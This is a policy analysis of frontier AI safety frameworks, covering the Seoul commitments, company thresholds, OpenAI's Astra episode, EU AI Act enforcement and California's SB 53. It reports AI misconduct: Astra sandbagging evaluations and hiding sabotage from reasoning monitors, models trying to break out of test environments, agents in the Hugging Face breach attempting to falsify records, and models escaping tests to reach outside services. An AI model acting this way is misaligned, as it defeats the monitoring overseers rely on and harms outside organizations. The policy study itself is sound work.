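Anthropic's promise to pause was the best known, but Anthropic and fifteen other companies made a similar one at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists all sixteen: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes the GLM models that the US institute tested.

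Each company promised to publish a safety framework, with thresholds for severe risk, by the Paris summit in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Because this covered training as well as release, sixteen companies had, on paper, accepted a scaling condition. But each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could penalize a company that broke its promise. Anthropic's current policy requires a delay in only two situations, which is hard to reconcile with what the company signed in Seoul.

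### Who published a framework

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published frameworks. A companion tracker, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signers that still had no framework in December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

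That means ten of the original sixteen signers and two of the four latecomers kept the promise to publish, though some of the ten missed the deadline. Williams and Freund still counted twelve in March 2026. The companies that published include most of the leading American developers but none of the three Chinese signers. Two other important Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, never signed. So the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came mostly from companies with no published rule about when to stop.

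METR counts published frameworks without judging their quality, and it warns readers not to take its list as an endorsement of what the companies wrote. The frameworks share a basic structure of tests for severe risks, security measures, safeguards on release and some form of accountability.

### Where each company would stop

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A "High" model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A "Critical" model creates an unprecedented danger. In cybersecurity, that means finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In AI research, one sign would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

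Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and adds lower "tracked" levels for some risks. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophes the company wants to prevent and assesses how much a model would contribute to them.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Meta (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
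| Lower threshold | High: no release until safeguards are sufficient; stronger security during development | Tracked level: safeguards in proportion to the risk | High: no release until safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
| Upper threshold | Critical: halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Critical level: no public release until an internal body accepts a written argument that the model is safe enough | Critical: continue development only if the risk is acceptable |
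| Can training stop? | Yes, at Critical | Only because of weak security | Yes, at Critical |
| If a rival is less careful | May lower its safeguards, on three conditions | May treat its own model as adding little risk, and may settle for matching rivals' security | Compares its model with similar ones when assessing risk |

All three companies measure a model's danger against a world without advanced AI, so a rival's reckless release shouldn't change whether a model crosses a threshold. But it can change what OpenAI and Google DeepMind do next, and Google DeepMind has the looser rule. If other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, the company can conclude that its own release adds little risk, and the rule doesn't require it to disclose that reasoning to the public.

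Google DeepMind also never explicitly promises to stop training. For weapons and cyberattacks, it requires safeguards against misuse only before an external release. Its security requirement applies to further development, but the company can meet it by matching how well others protect similar models. For a model that could automate all of Google's AI research, it recommends much stronger security but adds that the whole field must adopt it, which is close to Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment to pause.

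xAI doesn't fit the table well, because the main limits in its August 2025 framework concern how a finished system behaves rather than what a model is able to do. The system had to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information, and to lie less than half the time on a public honesty test called MASK. Those were conditions for release. They are easy to check, which is a real advantage, but a model that lies 45% of the time under pressure would pass, and a low score for answering dangerous questions shows little about what a thief could do with the model's weights.

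### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI published its current framework on 15 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported two changes. The company had previously ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a "high risk" one with appropriate safeguards. It would also consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar.

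The first change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, while the new labels apply to a model before OpenAI adds safeguards.

The second change deserves more attention. If a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires for that kind of risk. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also:

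- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk;
- acknowledge publicly that it is making the adjustment;
- stay more protective than the rival, and share information to prove it.

These conditions are stricter than the ones Anthropic had adopted six months earlier. OpenAI can act only after a rival has crossed a threshold, while Anthropic could act when a rival was about to cross one. The duty to remain safer than the rival is also a useful limit on a race to the bottom, but it would mean almost nothing if the rival were reckless enough.

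However, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, may also consider how much risk other companies' models already create when it decides whether safeguards are good enough. The three conditions don't apply to that judgment. OpenAI's executives can then reject the group's advice, with oversight from a board committee.

An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described the new version as better organized and more serious about misaligned models inside the company. But it also noted that the framework didn't state how much assurance safeguards had to provide, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". That was a reasonable reading in 2025, when no OpenAI model had come near the Critical threshold.

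### Astra crosses the line

One did in August 2026. OpenAI was already slowing down because of the Hugging Face breach, so two different causes overlapped in what followed:

- In July, after the breach, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.
- On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the breach.
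- On 28 August, it restarted the large run.
- On 1 September, it declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.
- On 3 September, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence for the declaration was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5. Astra might have seen the browser flaws in that test during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on it, Astra discovered and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break out of a well-defended browser and take full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

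According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's August response paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and better protection for the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as a slowdown that the framework required. But at Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development", though only until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company that announces new safeguards on the same day as the test result can argue that it has already met that condition.

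OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that securing the company's research systems caused great cost and delay. Eleven days after the first warning, many tasks involving Astra were still on hold. OpenAI had also begun monitoring everything Astra did with software tools, which it estimated used about a fifth as much computing as the activity being monitored. If an alert about a serious breach can't be dismissed within 30 minutes, staff are expected to stop the work.

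This is the best evidence so far against the loss view. A developer's test result crossed a threshold it had published in advance, and the developer voluntarily held back work until it had better safeguards, even though the delay hurt the company.

But the refutation is only partial. The longest delays began with the breach, so OpenAI might have imposed most of them without any test. The delay was also short. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after the first warning about it and two days after the formal declaration. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still promising an update. The company therefore had to work out what a Critical model required while developing one and preparing to sell it.

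### Were the safeguards good enough?

OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. Everyone else got a version trained to refuse harmful requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated some of the conditions of the Hugging Face attack, using the hardest tasks from the same cyber evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra did so in none.

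OpenAI also disclosed a worrying result. Its monitors rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and Astra can control that reasoning better than its predecessor could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that this happened mostly when Astra was instructed to do it, and that Astra was otherwise better behaved. Even so, one of the main safeguards for the release had become less reliable for the model where it mattered most.

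Outside testers helped attack the safeguards, but OpenAI decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. Accounts differ on who inside the company makes such assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI insists that the team remains. Disbanding the team would matter more than an ordinary reorganization, because a framework that depends on the company's own judgment is only as good as the people who exercise it.

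OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before staff can use such a model internally, and a bad result can block that use. This requirement, part of the Astra episode, goes beyond the capability tests that most company policies rely on.

Meta's case involved a lower threshold. Meta (2026) found on 9 July that its model Muse Spark 1.1 reached "high risk" before safeguards, although not for loss of control. It added several layers of protection, concluded that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower", and released the model. The program's designers meant ordinary cases to work this way, but the company again assessed its own model.

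### Did the others follow Anthropic?

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Meta and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks that April, so their revisions are a fair test of that concern.

Meta's new threshold labels differ from the old ones mostly in tone. Meta (2025) labeled its Critical threshold "Stop development" and its High threshold "Do not release", while the new version labels them "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". The new labels sound looser, but the old version also let Meta continue once it had found adequate safeguards, and the new one still makes further development conditional on reducing the risk.

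In other ways, the new framework is "more rigorous", as Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) claims. A model used to reach the Critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. It can now reach it if continued development could "substantially contribute" to one, which is an easier condition to meet. Meta added loss of control to its list of risks and promised public reports with each major release. It also plans to give authorities, where appropriate, summaries of the dangers from models it uses only internally.

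Some of Meta's detailed rules became weaker or were weak from the start. The 2025 version restricted a Critical model to a small number of experts, while the new one requires only "heightened access controls". In one example of its standard for release, Meta would accept a model that refused or safely answered 80% of dangerous biology questions, and 40% when users tried standard tricks to get around its safeguards. An attacker using those tricks might get unsafe answers to more than half the questions. Meta may require higher scores for riskier models, but such a low score is a strange example to choose.

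Google DeepMind mostly tightened its framework. According to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the two main changes are that the company tracks some risks earlier and sets a higher security standard for models that people could misuse. The new standard is meant to protect against insiders and well-funded criminals, but not the most capable foreign governments.

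OpenAI left its Preparedness Framework in place and published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to satisfy California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. The new framework covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. It also covers manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework's list of risks in 2025. Its plainest rule is that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. The instruction to halt development is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation of its approach and as including practices that go beyond the law. This could matter a great deal, because the law gives regulators a reason to examine the new framework, while OpenAI's strongest promise is in the Preparedness Framework.

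The feared general retreat has not happened, at least in these three companies' written rules. One reason may be that they had less to give up than Anthropic. Google DeepMind's current rules contain no clear promise to stop training, and ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI had made its safeguards depend partly on what rivals did. New laws in Europe and California may also have made it awkward to publish a weaker framework in 2026. Or the companies may have had more dangerous models to deal with, as OpenAI certainly did.

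At the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty signers of the Seoul commitments had published a framework, and OpenAI and Meta had written rules that could stop a model's development. As of December 2026, both still have such rules, and OpenAI has slowed one model's development partly because of a test. Google DeepMind has stricter security standards but would stop training only for security reasons. Testing and publication have improved at all three companies. The commitments still have no enforcement mechanism, and each company decides for itself when it has crossed a threshold and when it is safe to continue.

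## The European Union's code and its enforcement

In the European Union, too, a company first judges for itself whether its model is safe enough to train and sell. But since August 2026 a regulator has been able to question that judgment, examine the model and fine the company. These powers come from the AI Act, a broad law that also covers chatbots, deepfakes and AI built into regulated products. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers of the most advanced models can comply, and contains a promise much like the one Anthropic dropped.

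### Which models the Act covers

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the legal definition as a risk that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. The effect may come from the models' wide reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

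The Act uses training compute as a proxy for risk, as Biden's order did. It presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's main threshold. GPT-4 had probably already passed that level, so the European rules covered the kind of model then on sale. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can revise the criteria as technology changes, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, for instance after an alert from a panel of outside scientists.

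The 10²⁵ threshold is becoming outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the rules would apply to only five to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. A small regulator can't examine hundreds of models closely, so leaving the threshold unchanged would probably weaken enforcement against the few that matter most.

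Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

In between, the EU amended the Act through a package usually called the digital omnibus, which postponed the rules for some high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, until December 2027 or August 2028. But the Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. None of the reported changes affects the four duties.

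### The code, step by step

The duties are short and general, so the code's Safety and Security chapter fills in the detail. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for companies that sign.

A signatory first writes a safety framework like those companies had promised in Seoul. It describes the company's risk tiers, the safeguards required at each tier, and when the company expects to build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, gets an unredacted copy. The forecasts give the EU some of the early notice that the US government lost when Trump revoked Biden's order.

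Next, the company identifies the risks. It must always consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior.

A signatory must cover both loss of control and manipulation. The US institute's official duties don't mention loss of control, and OpenAI had removed manipulation from its Preparedness Framework three months before the code appeared. A signatory must also look for other systemic risks and write scenarios of how each might cause harm.

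In the next step, evaluation, testers have to try at least as hard as a real attacker would to draw out the model's abilities, and guard against the model deliberately doing badly. They examine what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, so the chapter includes something like the alignment evaluations that most company policies left out. They should also have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. This is meant to prevent problems like the one METR complained about, when it had too little time to test o3.

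The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. Its risk tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. The company must also leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail, similar to the buffer Holden Karnofsky recommended in 2024.

The requirement to define a tier that the model has not reached could be awkward for a company with a very capable model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has only two thresholds, and GPT-6 Astra reached the upper one for cyberattacks. If OpenAI's European framework used the same two levels, the company would have needed to define a third before releasing Astra.

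The code's most important provision is that signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding. Where necessary, it must also keep the model off the market, restrict it or recall it.

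### Outsiders and incident reports

Companies must also bring in independent outside evaluators. The code allows two exceptions (Samwald et al.): the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. A company that uses the second exception must count the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty.

An evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. METR would probably meet this test. It's less clear whether Accenture, which Anthropic pays, would. A large firm can argue that it doesn't depend on any single client, but the new partnership is worth a lot of money, and the AI Office might reasonably ask about it.

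Once a model is on the market, the company must also give some outside evaluators free access to it. The company can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This is better protection than OpenAI's published terms give its embedded assessors, but it applies only to models already on the market.

By the time it releases a model, the company must send the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, with all the relevant test results. It may redact only what national security law requires it to. For the public, the company publishes only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary can leave out sensitive commercial information.

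If something goes wrong, the deadline for the first incident report depends on the harm:

| What the model helped cause | Days to report after learning of its role |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 |

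The company then updates the Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went "far beyond current industry practices" (CSET). In 2025 this fairly described the chapter's procedures, particularly the outside evaluations and the unredacted reports. It was less accurate about the decision to stop development, because Anthropic and OpenAI already had written rules that could halt it.

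### Is it a scaling condition in law?

The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, but Article 55, which contains these duties, has no rule that training or release must stop when safeguards are missing. The code has such a rule, but it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance.

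A signatory that went ahead despite unacceptable risks would therefore lose its easiest way to prove that it had obeyed the law, a consequence that breaking the Seoul commitments did not have. It would have to persuade the Commission that it had reduced the risks some other way, which would be difficult if it had called them unacceptable in its own report.

The company, though, defines the risk tiers, runs most of the tests and decides how much risk is acceptable. It doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, and the Office may not see the full report until the release. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later, when people may have been using the model for three weeks.

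Under the EU's code, as under Anthropic's old policy, a company facing a costly halt has a reason to decide that its model is safe enough. The EU partly addresses this by letting someone else check the decision afterwards. That may work well for a model offered through the company's own service, because the company can withdraw it, but it would do little about an open-weight model, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

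The code also makes no exception for companies whose rivals are reckless. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed it, though their own policies let them do less on safety in that situation. They might use similar reasoning under the code, arguing that a model adds little risk when similar ones are already available. The code doesn't clearly rule out this argument, but the companies would have to justify it to a regulator in an unredacted document. If the Commission accepted it, the promise to stop would become much weaker.

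### Who signed and who did not

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms to which the safety chapter may never apply. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules.

Meta is missing from the Commission's list. So are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, the Chinese developers whose models the US institute tested.

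A company that stays off the list still has the four duties, and must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses (*Article 55*). Meta could submit its own framework, for example, but it would have to show that the framework was adequate without relying on an approved method. The Commission might start with manipulation, which Meta's framework doesn't cover.

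Signing the code may change more for Mistral than for any other signatory. The company had not kept its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, but the code requires it to give one to the AI Office if it sells a model with systemic risk.

### The AI Office's staff and powers

In June 2026 the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In July the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The people who led the drafting of the code had wanted 100 in the safety unit. They compared the Office unfavorably with the UK institute, which had no regulation to enforce but had recruited leading experts from AI companies by paying well and hiring quickly.

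Unlike the British institute, the AI Office has a legal right to see models, but it has far fewer people to use that right than the institute, which has more than 100 technical staff.

In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to help the Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had criticized Anthropic for how it used its promise to pause. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert that lets the Commission demand information or evaluate a model, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

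Until August 2026, the EU depended on companies' goodwill for access, much as Britain does. Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, for instance. Now the Commission can:

- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model and require the developer to provide access;
- require a developer to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

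A company with yearly sales of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, which would be significant even for a leading developer. The threat of losing the European market might worry it more. Rules on how the Commission gets access to models and conducts cases that may lead to fines took effect on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

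The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which might have been useful to the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October if they had information about systemic risks. But the code lists not punishing staff who go to the authorities as only one example of good practice, and that example doesn't clearly cover an employee who talks to METR.

### The first inquiries

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked how companies protected their models, let outsiders test them and monitored them after release.

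The more serious inquiries concern the Hugging Face breach and a similar incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model gained access to three organizations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews first reported the story on 14 October in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). No American or British testing body could have compelled the companies to provide more information.

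On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Bloomberg's report as cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A fine would require a formal case, so any penalty is still some time away.

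The companies have a poor record of reporting incidents. LawAI found that OpenAI reported one incident to the AI Office. But the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on another incident, in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai.

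Benifei thinks the AI Office has the power it needs but lacks political backing, money and expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that even restricting a model's sale might not help much, because a company can say it has fixed the problem or moved to a different model. Pandit suggested regulators might require limits on a model's internet access until its developer had dealt with the safety problem. That would suit these cases better than a recall, because the danger came from how the companies ran their tests.

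### Does the law cover a model that nobody can buy?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defense, because the Act excludes AI models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Both incidents happened during tests, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts a product on the market. He saw no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply before then.

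The Commission reads the law differently. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Article 55 supports this reading, since it requires companies to assess risks that may come from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use (RGPD's *Article 55*). Those words would mean little if the duty began only at release. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

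The Commission has the better argument for a model that its developer eventually sells, but its position is weaker for one that never reaches the market, because the exclusion seems to describe that case. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated the main model in the attack. If OpenAI never sells that model, the first big case under the Act may depend on the least certain part of the law.

Timing could cause another dispute. The Hugging Face breach happened in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. OpenAI might argue that the Commission can't fine it for what it did before August.

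The Commission can't settle these questions by itself. Its guidelines on general-purpose models aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges. If the court accepted a broad research exemption, a company could avoid the Act by keeping its strongest models in-house and using them to build the next ones. The code's promise about development would then have no legal force, and Europe's scaling condition would in practice apply only to release.

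### What moved to Brussels, and what was already there

The AI Act took effect in August 2024, five months before Trump returned to office. The Commission appointed the leaders of the code's drafting in about October 2024, before the US election, and *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was circulating by January 2025. These dates don't support the suggestion, sometimes made by supporters of the relocation view, that the program left Washington for Brussels.

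| | Already in place by 19 January 2025 | Added since |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | Evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | The code's detailed version, July 2025 |
| Scaling condition | None in force | The code's promise to proceed only if risks are acceptable |
| Companies | Voluntary promises made in Seoul | 21 full signatures, and xAI's on safety |
| Enforcement | Powers and fines due in August 2026 | Formal requests; investigations planned |

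The program's ideas entered the EU's legal system through a process that began before the change in Washington. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who recommended conditional commitments in 2024, chaired one of the groups that wrote the code's safety chapter. The chapter turned company frameworks into documents that a regulator can demand and criticize.

After 2025 the European rules mattered more because they had less competition. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to satisfy the code. In November 2025 METR (2025) published an example framework based on the code and California's law, so one of the program's original designers was now helping companies meet legal requirements. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said she would bring leading AI companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology.

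None of this replaced what Washington lost, since the EU can't stop an American company from training a model for use only in the United States. A company might also delay or withhold a model in Europe while selling it elsewhere, which would protect Europeans from some misuse but not from a cyberattack launched with the model abroad. Europe has the most influence when a company wants one set of safety procedures worldwide, and that influence depends on how much the company values the European market.

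At the end of 2025, developers of the most advanced models had legal duties in the EU to test them, reduce their risks and report incidents, but the Commission could not yet punish violations. As of December 2026, it can demand access to a model, order it off the market and impose large fines, and it is preparing its first formal investigations of frontier developers. It has a small staff for this work, and the public sees only summaries of what companies report. Most leading American developers have promised not to proceed if a model's risks are unacceptable, but they judge this themselves, and no court has decided whether the law applies to models they never sell.

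## California's frontier AI law

California's SB 53, like the EU's code, requires a company to write its own safety framework. The European Commission can examine a company's models or order one off the market, but under SB 53 state officials can only fine a company, such as for breaking its published rules. A bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a year earlier would have gone much further.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

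The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) called SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law. SB 1047 would also have held every covered developer to the same safety standard, whereas SB 53 mostly holds each developer to a standard it sets itself.

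The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and of large modified versions | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
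| Testing | A written procedure, ready before training, for judging whether the model poses an unreasonable risk | A published description of how the company sets and assesses its own thresholds |
| Audits | An independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | The ability to stop training and shut down every copy the developer controls | None |
| Release | Banned if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a summary of risk assessments due by the release date |
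| Incident reports | To the attorney general, for events that raise the risk of critical harm | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, mostly for events that have already hurt people; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they go to the attorney general or the labor commissioner | Protected if they go to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company; large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel |
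| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's maximum penalties would have risen with a model's training cost, whereas SB 53's maximum is the same for every model. Under SB 1047, at the percentages given by the law firm Pillsbury, a developer whose model barely met the $100 million threshold would have faced up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

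SB 53's framework requirement applies only to companies above a revenue threshold, so a new company with billions from investors but few customers could train one of the world's most capable models without writing a framework. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that an earlier draft set the threshold at $100 million. That draft would also have required companies to disclose whether they could shut their models down, but the final law does not.

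SB 1047's ban would have covered a developer's own use of a model as well as sales. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, its developer could have used it only for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. The developer couldn't have used the model to write the company's software, for example. The ban was narrower than the pause Anthropic had promised because it did not stop training. But before training a model, developers would have needed a safety protocol that stated when they would shut the model down, including during training.

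SB 1047 also required developers to write the protocol objectively, and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether they had followed it. SB 53 has no such rule, and the first dispute under it was about unclear wording.

The definitions of an incident in SB 1047 and SB 53 differ more than they appear to. SB 1047 would have required a company to report a model acting on its own, or the theft of a model's weights, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 covers theft and loss of control only if someone is injured or killed. It also covers actual catastrophes, as well as cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If someone stole a model's weights, the company would therefore not have to tell California until the theft led to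 injury or death. A company that had signed the EU's code would have five days to report the theft to the AI Office.

The Hugging Face breach would probably have counted as an incident under SB 1047. Under SB 53, the answer may depend on whether the agents' attempts to falsify records amounted to deceiving OpenAI.

SB 53 wrote publication into law more fully than the program's other functions, and it added weak enforcement. It gives no state agency access to models, requires no particular test and pays for no testers. It also omits the Board of Frontier Models that SB 1047 would have created. A scaling condition has legal force in California only if a company chooses to put one in its framework.

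### What a company has to do

A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework that explains, among other things:

- how it decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability;
- how it reduces the danger;
- how it reviews that work before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it protects unreleased models from theft.

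The law sets no minimum for any of these. A California Assembly committee noted in September 2025 that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. On that reading, a company can comply without using outside assessors if it discloses that it uses none.

Each time a company covered by California's law releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved. About every three months, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. The law covers internal models more clearly than the EU's, which may not apply to a model that isn't on the market. But the public can't see the summaries about internal use, and companies can redact trade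 secrets from the documents they publish.

The law's most important requirement is that companies comply with their own safety frameworks. They could break their Seoul commitments without penalty. A week after xAI adopted a 50% limit on lying in the MASK honesty test, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the work of the watchdog group The Midas Project. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Nobody could make xAI defend that argument in 2025, but since January 2026 the attorney general has been able to challenge such an argument in court.

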